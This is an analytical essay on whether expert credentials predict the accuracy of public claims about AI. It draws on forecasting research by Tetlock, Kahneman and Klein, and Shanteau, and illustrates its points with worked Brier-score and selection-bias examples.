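# Do expert credentials predict whether public claims about AI are accurate?

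## What counts as an expert, a claim and an error

A credential is a public mark of standing in a field, such as a doctorate, a professorship, a citation record or a major prize. In public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), enthusiasts and sceptics both cite credentials as a reason to believe a speaker. Governments rely on them too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of technological prediction, reports that policy leaders often defer to a community of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers, and that the public relies on cues from elites because it knows little about how AI works. Whether this deference leads people to true beliefs can be tested. Psychologists and political scientists have studied versions of this question for decades, mostly outside AI, and enough claims about AI have now come true or failed to allow some direct checks.

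In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Patel introduced him as the winner of that year's Turing Award, "the Nobel Prize for computer science". They discussed large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to follow instructions and reason. Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end. According to Patel's summary in the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argues that LLMs cannot learn on the job and that making them larger will not change this, so continual learning will need a new architecture.

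Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LLMs since 2019, treated the interview as decisive in *Game over for pure LLMs*. He listed eminent people who had come to share his critique, including the Nobel laureate Demis Hassabis, and wrote that once the LLM camp had lost Sutton, "it's game over". A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh site scolded Patel for having "argued with a world-class expert".

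Sutton's prize could settle the question only if "dead end" had a meaning definite enough for the claim to be true or false. Prize-winners would also have to be right about the prospects of LLMs more often than the researchers without prizes who disagree with them, and Sutton won his prize for inventing learning methods, not for predicting which would succeed. Marcus's names would also have to be a fair sample of eminent opinion, but he lists only converts. He leaves out Geoffrey Hinton, who is as eminent as anyone on the list and left Google in May 2023 over fears about the future of AI.

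Patel instead replied to the argument. In the follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitating human text is a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, and that this imitation can help models learn better from experience afterwards. Patel added that fossil fuels are not renewable either, yet burning them did not put civilisation on a dead-end track. Patel may be wrong, but a listener can assess these points without knowing what awards anyone has won.

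### Three comparisons

*Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) takes its account of expertise from the psychologist Ericsson and from Collins and Evans. On this account, an expert has mastered a subject through experience and instruction, and becoming one requires both individual accomplishment and recognition by others. Credentials record the recognition, but a listener wants to know about the accomplishment, especially whether it covers the claim being made.

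Whether experts know better depends on whom they are being compared with. The reader who scolded Patel was comparing an expert with a member of the public. Marcus needed to compare more eminent experts with less eminent ones, since plenty of trained researchers work on LLMs and believe in them. Evidence that computer scientists know more about AI than the public does would give some support to the reader's complaint but none to Marcus's argument.

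Studies also compare experts with skilled generalists, who are good at judging evidence or probabilities but have no training in the subject. The best-known are superforecasters, whom researchers select for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. As *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the term means only the top level of human forecasting, and recent studies often apply it to the pooled answers of a group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that AI researchers have domain expertise without forecasting expertise and that superforecasters have the reverse. It finds no empirical basis for weighting the two groups on questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across the board. Some individuals have both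 skills, but the division describes the groups that most studies compare.

Armstrong and Sotala, cited in the same review, analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This is a poor result for experts, but it doesn't show how they would compare with good forecasters or whether the best-known experts did better than the rest.

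### Five kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement about what AI systems can or cannot do at the time of speaking. It is the easiest kind of claim to check, because one can name the system and the task and run the test. One clear success establishes that a system can do a task, but a claim that it cannot is less secure, because it holds only while competent attempts fail and may stop being true with the next model. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026) reports an example that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave in a set of interviews in the magazine *Undark*. ChatGPT tells a user to fix the dishwasher by pressing the red button to the left of the door, and the user finds two red buttons. A person would look the machine over and work out which one was meant. Mitchell doubts that the model could reliably apply its own advice, which anyone could test by showing it photos of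 a dishwasher.

Some capability claims are harder to test than they look. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing and added that, as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, which is good evidence that the proof did not come from a single prompt but weaker evidence about what the model would have managed with less help. Only a run with less help could show that.

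A forecast is a statement about what will have happened by a given date, ideally with a probability attached. It can be scored numerically if it has a date, a clear criterion and a probability, but many public forecasts lack at least one of these. "AGI is a decade away" has a rough date but no probability, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that no forecast of AGI has yet resolved, and that accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will score above 90 percent on a named test by a named year, may not carry over to distant, vague ones.

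An in-principle claim, that some kind of system could never do a thing however far anyone develops it, goes further than either. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of failures proves it. The computer scientist Peter Denning made several in a 2026 book, *Turing's Mistake*. According to InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026), Denning holds that machine learning cannot acquire tacit knowledge, the part of human experience that nobody can put into words or symbols, and that this puts common sense, practical skill, emotion, culture and everyday dealings with people out of reach. One piece of evidence is Cyc, a project that spent 40 years entering 25 million items of common-sense knowledge by hand and never produced an intelligent system. But Cyc's failure is evidence against writing common sense down, which a system that learns from examples doesn't depend on. Denning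 also allows that networks of AI agents are beginning to form a tacit knowledge of their own, which makes it hard to say what a counterexample would look like. A review of the book, Sandle's *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (2026), puts its central question much more mildly, as which parts of human intelligence people should not mistake for computation.

Sutton's position raises the same problem. 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026), a Chinese report on a July 2026 conference speech, reports Sutton as saying that learning from human data has reached its limit and that this paradigm has no way to generate new knowledge, though today's AI is "very useful". The Riemann proof came four months later, and whether it refutes the claim depends on what "this paradigm" means. If it means LLMs as people now use them, the proof counts heavily against the claim, even though a human guided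 the work. If it means learning only from human text, the claim survives, because current models also train by trial and reward, but then it hardly applies to the systems that companies sell. The phrase "pure LLMs" in Marcus's title raises the same question. An in-principle claim is worth scoring only if the speaker has said beforehand which systems it covers.

Claims that a model "understands" or "is intelligent" are conceptual claims, and people can disagree about them even when they agree on everything the system does. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes a debate on chatbots and understanding between Emily Bender, a computational linguist who helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. Bender also took part in the *Undark* interviews, where, according to Antipov, she argued that readers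 who meet fluent text assume a mind behind it and supply the meaning themselves. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defined intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to surroundings, and concluded that machines already have it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that any single ability called intelligence exists. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, complained that the experts mostly thought human and machine intelligence were fundamentally different without showing what makes the difference. Conceptual claims, such as those about "real understanding", have no outcome to score. Once a speaker defines the term, as Anandkumar did, the claim becomes a capability claim and can be tested.

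Value judgments are about what people ought to do or care about. For example, Marcus writes in his post on Sutton that a small fraction of the money going into LLMs should pay for research on the alternatives. No event could show this to be true or false, although the factual premises behind it may be checkable.

Speakers rarely separate the five kinds of claim. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) combines three in a few lines. He says that LLMs still fail on data unlike their training data (a capability claim), that the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy puts AGI a decade away (a second-hand forecast), and that LLMs are not the "royal road" to AGI (close to an in-principle claim). He also mentions Sutton's and Hassabis's prizes, as if they supported all three claims equally.

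### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all of a speaker's forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Suppose two speakers, Adler and Brook, answer the same five questions about the coming year. Adler deals in certainties. Brook hedges.

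| Event | Happened? | Adler | Squared gap | Brook | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a named medical exam | Yes | 100% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A named company releases a new model | Yes | 100% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A named country bans chatbots in schools | No | 0% | 0.00 | 20% | 0.04 |
| A robot finishes a set household course | Yes | 100% | 0.00 | 40% | 0.36 |
| A model gets full marks on a new test | No | 100% | 1.00 | 60% | 0.36 |
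| **Average** | | | **0.200** | | **0.168** |

Adler was on the right side of 50% four times out of five, and Brook three times. Brook still has the better score, because Adler was completely certain the one time Adler was wrong, and the penalty for that miss was larger than the penalty for all of Brook's errors combined.

Brook's better score does not show that Brook knows more. If Adler had made the same five calls at 80% confidence, Adler's score would have been 0.160, slightly better than Brook's. If an event's real chance is p and the speaker states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. The first is the penalty for misstating one's confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p, so a speaker who wants a good score has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Adler was right 80% of the time and certain every time, so the formula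 gives 0.04 + 0.16, which is the 0.200 in the table.

Adler lacks calibration, the match between stated confidence and frequency. Of the claims a calibrated speaker makes at 70%, about 70% come true. A single failed forecast at 70% is therefore not an error in the ordinary sense, since three in ten such forecasts should fail. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a speaker who says 50% about every event in a long series, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but tells the audience nothing about which ones will happen. Five questions are also far too few to judge anyone by. If the robot had fallen over, Adler would have scored 0.400 and Brook 0.128. Scores are comparable only when the speakers answered the same questions, or questions of similar difficulty, which pundits who choose their own topics almost never do.

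### Which field covers which claim

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne named the practice of experts passing judgment in fields where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, the chemist with two Nobel Prizes who championed vitamin C against medical opinion. The boundary Pauling crossed is fairly clear, but the boundary of AI expertise is not, because the term "AI" does not refer to a single subject. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it never has, because it was a marketing term in the 1950s and people now apply it to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and chatbots. Even if Bender is too harsh about the motives behind the term, calling someone an "AI expert" does not specify what they are an expert in.

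Surveys of "AI experts" often include people from different fields. Of the 170 people who gave a home discipline in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of a much older survey, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers and 14 came from psychology or cognitive science. Knowledge is uneven even within computer science. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% of the AI experts surveyed did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. And 58% did not know "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. People who don't know these terms may still have useful things to say about the risk, but the results suggest that skill in building AI and knowledge of AI safety are separate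 things.

So one has to decide claim by claim whether a speaker is within the field, by asking what evidence the claim rests on. Machine learning covers how an architecture behaves in training. Linguistics bears on what a system would have to learn to master grammar, and cognitive science bears on how people and machines differ in learning it. Mathematicians can judge whether a proof is new and interesting, and economists can study what AI is doing to wages and output. What "understanding" means is largely a philosophical question. Sutton's interview covers topics from several fields in about an hour. Whether LLMs can learn continually is close to his own field. Whether humans learn by imitation is a question that developmental psychologists study. The last part of the interview is about AI as humanity's successor, where much of the disagreement is over values. Sutton's Turing Award is relevant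 to the first of these topics but has little bearing on the other two.

Judging many claims takes expertise in more than one field. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, call such questions "hybridized". *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which takes both engineering and climatology. An expert in only one of them knows more than a layperson but is still trespassing on the other. The remedy is for people from the different fields to work together. The researchers and members of the public in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) seem to have recognized that whether AI could have subjective experience is also a question for several fields. Both groups rated the expertise of technical AI researchers as most important, with neuroscientists and psychologists less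 than a tenth of a point behind.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a fair objection to drawing these boundaries by asking who decides which discipline owns a question. It also complains that Ballantyne hardly considers the good that outsiders do. A discipline that could declare a question its own could shut out the people best placed to notice its mistakes. Asking what evidence a claim needs avoids some of this problem, because that test admits an outsider who has learned the relevant evidence and excludes a professor who has not. The test still requires judgment, which can be hard for hybridized questions.

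Including experts from the right fields doesn't produce agreement either. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, concluding that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson reports for the University of California that the four scholars, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, had discussed the question at length over the previous year. That is close to the collaboration Ballantyne recommends. Yet Bender, a linguist like Leon Bergen, one of the four, sees no convincing sign of thought in the same kind of system.

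## Theory: when training in a field should make claims more accurate

Training in the right field helps only if people in that field can learn to make the judgment in question, and in some fields they cannot. By the early 1990s, psychologists had reached conflicting conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had found that experts often judge badly because they rely on misleading rules of thumb, while cognitive scientists had found that experts outdo novices in nearly every aspect of thinking. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both conclusions were correct but incomplete, because the two groups had studied different experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge how people behave, and cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

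Shanteau held that competence requires knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, cognitive skill, good decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics. A doctorate is good evidence of knowledge and some evidence of cognitive skill, but it doesn't change whether the task is suitable.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives Shanteau's lists of occupations in which experts perform well and occupations in which they perform badly. The first list includes astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants, livestock judges and grain inspectors. The second includes stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts, who did badly despite their experience. Court judges are on the second list even though they have more prestige than grain inspectors, so prestige does not separate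 the two. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because they do some parts of their work well and others poorly. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less reliable on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals.

### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their account, intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the match supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues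 by asking the nurses about particular cases, and some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Such skill develops only where the environment is regular, meaning that what a person can observe is reliably related to what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess offers both, and by one estimate masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Weather forecasting does too, because forecasters make predictions for years and find out within a day whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when meteorologists had put the chance at 90%. But forecasters do less well with hail than with temperature.

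The experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied were no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, and illustrate this by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived female. The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, because experts would also fail if events were partly predictable but the results came too late, and too ambiguously, for anyone to learn from them. In that case, a statistical trend, or a person who carefully checked their past forecasts against the results, might still do better.

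Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so made the hunches come true by spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this one "wicked".

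Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but much of what a scientist knows comes from other people's tests. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students do not rediscover each treatment by trial and error, because their training passes on the results of thousands of studies. A specialist can therefore be right about something without having had personal feedback on it, if others in the field got that feedback and recorded it honestly. If nobody has tested a belief, training passes on any mistake in it, as happened for centuries with doctors' belief in bloodletting.

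### Knowing more without predicting better

Understanding a disease and predicting how a patient will fare are different skills. Camerer and Johnson (1991) open *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* with an imaginary fatal disease. An expensive drug can keep patients alive, and Congress decides to give it to those whose lives it can extend longest, but only a few specialists can predict who those patients are. Camerer and Johnson ask how experts can understand so much yet predict so poorly.

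According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), Camerer and Johnson found that in some fields training improves prediction but professional experience does not. In certain kinds of clinical assessment, graduate students and professionals both do better than novices, but the professionals do no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. Simple statistical formulas often did better than the experts. Kahneman and Klein describe a later review of 136 studies that compared such formulas with human judgment, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

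Part of the explanation is that experts favour rules in which the meaning of one fact depends on another. In one of Camerer and Johnson's examples, a woman hallucinates a raven next to her husband's head and says it reminds her of Poe's poem. A clinician concludes that she has a fantasy of dying or leaving him, like Poe's Lenore. Six facts give 15 pairs for building such rules, and people who know more have more pairs to choose from. An expert can therefore find a rule to fit almost any past case, but it may fail on the next one. In the same way, a specialist can point to a language model's training data, its architecture or the wording of the prompt to explain why it succeeded at one task and failed at a similar one. The explanation is much better evidence of understanding if the specialist gave it before seeing the result.

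Experts are also inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

An expert can beat a formula by knowing something the formula leaves out. In the standard example, which the website CogSci Summaries takes from Dawes and colleagues, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the person's broken leg. An engineer who knows that a company's latest training run has failed could likewise beat a trend line. But that knowledge comes from working at the company, so a Turing Award winner outside it would not have it.

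Knowledge improves people's best guesses. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which specialists and undergraduates answered questions about information technology, such as what share of Americans banked online in January 2001. The specialists' estimates were closer. Both groups also gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true answer. The specialists' ranges were narrower, but in both groups the ranges contained the answer less than half the time. So a specialist's estimate may be the better one to use even if the specialist's certainty is no more reliable than a student's.

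Theory gives least reason to expect differences in accuracy within a profession, such as between its most eminent specialists and the others. Marcus's appeal to Sutton depended on such a difference. Scouts for American football teams can tell which college players will do well, and any team's scouts would outperform novices. But Larrick and Feiler report that no team is reliably better at this than its rivals, because all of them have invested heavily in the same skill. Similarly, if leading AI researchers read the same papers and run similar experiments, prizes may do little to identify the best judges among them, even when all of them know far more than the public.

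### Applying the conditions to AI

Claims about how a training method works are the most similar to a weather forecaster's predictions. A researcher who changes the reward in a small experiment can often see within hours or days whether the model learned faster, and can repeat the experiment many times. Trained people should therefore know much more than outsiders about how these methods work. The main reservation is that few people get to train the largest models, and a professor who has only trained small ones has had no direct feedback on whether the results carry over to larger ones.

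Feedback on what today's models can do is just as fast, and anyone with access to a model can get it. Knowing how a model was trained only partly helps predict how well it will draft a contract or check a proof, so a doctorate in machine learning adds less than one might think. A lawyer or a mathematician may be better placed to judge the output. The danger is misleading, or "wicked", feedback. A critic whose readers send in chatbots' blunders sees mostly failures, and a developer who watches demonstrations sees mostly successes, so each finds daily confirmation of what they already believe. Choosing the test questions before seeing any answers avoids much of this bias.

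Predicting what models will do in five years is much harder. Each forecast takes five years to check, so even a long career provides only a few rounds of feedback, and the technology changes between them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied research on expert performance to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive and concluded that they are likely to be very unreliable. They still advised non-experts not to reject expert judgment confidently, since it may be the best tool available. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also puts AI among the fields where people tend to predict badly. It notes that individual forecasts differ by a century or so, so many must be badly wrong, though together they may still be informative. Forecasts of next year's score on a named benchmark should be better, because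 people can make many of them and learn from the results.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to confirm this pessimism by finding that expert and non-expert timelines matched. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the match to a mistake in how Armstrong and Sotala built and read a spreadsheet, and they agree. The correction leaves open whether the experts were better, so the case against long-range expert forecasts of AI has to rest on other evidence.

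An early episode in the field fits the theory fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues compared the 1956 Dartmouth conference proposal, in which leading scientists set out their hopes for AI, with the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They write that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus turned out to be right far more often. The Dartmouth scientists had the best possible credentials, but almost nobody had yet tried to build such systems, so they had very little feedback to learn from. This is a single comparison, and Armstrong and colleagues chose both cases because they were famous.

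Predictions about jobs depend on what models will be able to do and on how employers, workers and governments will respond. Machine-learning researchers have relevant training only for the first part. Economists have studied earlier technologies, but there are few close precedents. Employment figures arrive late and reflect interest rates and trade as well as AI. An economist's account of what has happened to wages so far is within the economist's field and based on data. A forecast that AI will abolish half of office jobs by 2035 has few of the features that make experts reliable, whether it comes from an economist or a computer scientist.

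### The speakers we hear are not a random sample

Even when training improves accuracy, an audience may not be able to see the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people have views on AI and 200 of them are eminent. A quarter of the eminent people and a quarter of the rest are bold, meaning they tend to make striking claims. Journalists quote everyone who is eminent or bold, and no one else. The table gives two invented sets of accuracy rates, one in which bold people have more insight than cautious people and one in which they are more careless.

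| Group | People | Quoted? | Claims right if the bold have insight | Claims right if the bold are careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent, bold | 50 | Yes | 80% | 50% |
| Eminent, cautious | 150 | Yes | 60% | 70% |
| Not eminent, bold | 200 | Yes | 65% | 35% |
| Not eminent, cautious | 600 | No | 45% | 55% |
| **All eminent people** | 200 | | **65%** | **65%** |
| **All others** | 800 | | **50%** | **50%** |
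| **Eminent people quoted** | 200 | | **65%** | **65%** |
| **Others quoted** | 200 | | **65%** | **35%** |

In the whole population, a quarter of eminent people and a quarter of everyone else are bold, so eminence and boldness are unrelated. Among the people quoted, a quarter of the eminent are bold, compared with all of the others, because people who aren't eminent are quoted only if they are bold. This selection creates a negative relationship between eminence and boldness, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

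The effect on accuracy depends on whether bold people are insightful or careless. If they are insightful, eminent people in the population are right 65% of the time, against 50% for the others. The 65% is the average for 50 bold eminent people who are right 80% of the time and 150 cautious ones who are right 60% of the time. Among those quoted, both the eminent and the others are right 65% of the time, so a newspaper reader would conclude that credentials don't predict accuracy. But among bold people alone, or cautious people alone, the eminent are still right more often, by 15 percentage points. If bold people are careless, the same selection doubles the apparent advantage of eminence, from 15 points to 30.

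Suppose journalists find cautious professors boring and quote only bold ones. If bold professors tend to be less careful, the eminent people they quote are right 50% of the time, as often as the average person who isn't eminent. This kind of selection could help explain why Tetlock found that famous political experts forecast worse than obscure ones.

Some evidence links bold forecasts to carelessness. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which economists whose extreme predictions came true did much worse in their later predictions. When there are many forecasters and few results, a striking success is often luck. It is less clear whether this holds for AI, because when a technology advances faster than most specialists expect, bold forecasts of progress will do well for a while, even those made for poor reasons.

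Selection also happens before anyone talks to a journalist. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to go into AI research, and AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that this makes experts' timelines too short, perhaps by a couple of decades. People may also become well-known critics of AI because they doubted it from the start, so agreement among many critics is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How knowledge goes stale

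A credential records what someone had learned by a certain date. In astronomy, most of that is still true 20 years later. In AI, a careful researcher may test a model, correctly report that it can't do something, and keep saying that AI can't do it after newer models can.

The damage depends on how quickly the facts change compared with how often people check them. Suppose half of all true statements of the form "no model can do this" become false each year. If a specialist verifies 100 of them and does not check again for two years, 75 will be false by then. If *r* is the time between checks divided by the time it takes half the statements to become false, the average share that is out of date between checks is 1 − (1 − 2^(−*r*)) / (*r* ln 2). This is 46% for the specialist, whose *r* is 2, and 8% for someone who checks every three months. In a field where half the statements become false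 in 20 years, someone who checks every two years is wrong about only 3% on average, so a checking habit that works well in one field can cause many errors in another.

Outdated claims about what AI cannot do make people too sceptical. People become too optimistic if they extrapolate a trend that has since slowed, or trust a demonstration that later tests failed to reproduce. Knowledge of mathematics and basic training methods stays current longer than knowledge of what particular products can do, so a researcher can be up to date on the first and years behind on the second.

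Expertise can make people slower to check what they think they know. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which consumers read about a new allergy medicine. Those who knew a lot about the subject learned less about the medicine's features than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they already knew them. When the researchers added a cue that the information was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid close attention and learned more than the less knowledgeable ones.

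## Long-run records of expert forecasts in politics, economics and public health

Tetlock spent about 20 years testing whether people who comment on politics and economics for a living can forecast events in those fields, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, with more than 12 years' experience on average. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), they made about 29,000 predictions, roughly 100 each. Some accounts give 82,361, probably because they count each probability separately and most questions required three.

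According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each of Tetlock's questions offered three outcomes, and participants divided ten points among them. For a question about the next election, the outcomes might be that the government would lose power, keep its position or strengthen it. For a question about economic growth, they might be growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock asked participants about their own specialties and about subjects they knew little about.

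He scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + *C* − *D*

Here *b* is the share of listed outcomes that happen, which is one third when every question lists three outcomes. To find *C*, the calibration error, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and averages the squared gap between that probability and the share of outcomes in the group that happened. *D*, discrimination, is the average squared gap between that share and *b*.

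Tetlock's benchmark for chance is a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which in effect gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Its *C* and *D* are both zero, so it scores 0.222. A hypothetical expert gives one outcome 80% and the other two 10% each, and the favoured outcome happens half the time. This expert picks the right outcome more often than the chimp but scores 0.253, which is worse. Knowledge lowers the expert's score by 0.014, and overconfidence raises it by 0.045. With 50% on the favourite and 25% on each of the others, the same expert would have scored 0.208, better than the chimp.

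The study's most famous result is that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, as Dan Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). This could mean that experts know very little, or that they know a fair amount but badly overstate how much. The average expert also did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models beat everyone.

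Specialists did about as well on their own subjects as professionals from other specialties, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. The specialists were more inclined to overestimate the chance of rare events. The non-specialists were sophisticated professionals, though summaries of the study often call them newspaper readers. The newspaper comparison comes from a remark by Kahneman. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that, at a lunch in Berkeley in the late 1980s, Kahneman said the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

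Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy either. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that in political and economic forecasting the added value of doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes is "disconcertingly close to zero". The claim about Nobel Prizes is probably an extrapolation, since they do not mention how many laureates took part. Everyone in the sample was already a professional, so the finding is only that a doctorate adds little to a career spent following politics. It does not show how people with doctorates compare with the general public.

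### Fame and thinking style

In Project Syndicate, Tetlock described two views of how experts' fame relates to their accuracy. One is that famous experts should be more accurate, because competition among pundits should remove those with poor records. The other is that they could be less accurate, because the media want entertainment.

Tetlock and his colleagues asked participants how often they advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). Those who did so more often were more overconfident, as were those with more Google hits. Tetlock suggested that confident experts attract more attention and may also seek it out. Specialists and non-specialists did about equally well on average, so Menand's conclusion in *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review, that knowing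 a lot can make a forecaster less reliable is too strong as a general statement. However, LeCompte reports that specialists devoted to one big theory did notably badly on long-range questions.

Tetlock called such people hedgehogs, after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's line that the hedgehog knows one big thing and the fox knows many. Hedgehogs apply one tool to many subjects and often call events certain or impossible, while foxes use many tools and sources and talk about probabilities. Gardner and Tetlock add that hedgehogs explaining a forecast are more likely to say "moreover", while foxes often say "however". Hedgehogs as a group did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the extrapolation rules, though not by much.

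The two groups also reacted differently to the results of their forecasts. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence in a view. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs moved 19% of that amount after a failed forecast and 80% after a success, while foxes moved 59% and 60%. Suppose the theorem called for a change of 30 percentage points each time. After one failure and one success, hedgehogs would have lost about 6 points and gained 24, leaving them 18 points more confident than before, while foxes would be about where they started.

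Tetlock tried several scoring adjustments to be fairer to hedgehogs, such as extra credit for bold forecasts that came true and allowances for difficult questions. Foxes stayed ahead unless he gave implausibly generous credit for near misses. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), by the economist Robin Hanson, discusses another defence, that hedgehogs are best at conditional forecasts, such as how a large stimulus would change GDP. Those are hard to score because nobody sees what the economy would have done without the stimulus. Hanson answered that hedgehogs usually claim to add forecasting value, and that Tetlock had hard data to question that claim.

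Foxes were more prone than hedgehogs to one error. When Tetlock had experts imagine detailed scenarios, they came to think each one more likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admires Tetlock's book but thinks it underestimates experts. Tetlock wanted to avoid annoying participants with "dumb questions", and Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that this would exclude any question on which experts had reached a solid consensus, such as whether France would still hold elections the following year. If Caplan is right, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that they are wrong about the core of their subject.

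Caplan added on Econlib (2007) that the questions were too easy for the chimp, because Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into reasonable categories. A chimp choosing among three plausible ranges for economic growth is right a third of the time. If it had to pick a whole number between −50% and 50%, it would be right about once in a hundred tries, and any economist would do much better.

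Caplan's best evidence is the study's one major comparison with laypeople, in which Berkeley psychology undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimp. So knowledge could make a difference on these questions, and the experts had something that bright students lacked. But a student who knew nothing could have tied with the chimp by giving every outcome a probability of one third. To do worse, the students must have been confident without good reason, so the comparison measures their overconfidence as well as their ignorance.

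The student result doesn't confirm Caplan's claim about easier questions, because Tetlock didn't ask any. When Caplan first made the objection, Hanson called it a fine hypothesis and hoped someone would test it. If Caplan is right, specialists might also outperform other professionals on questions where specialists agree.

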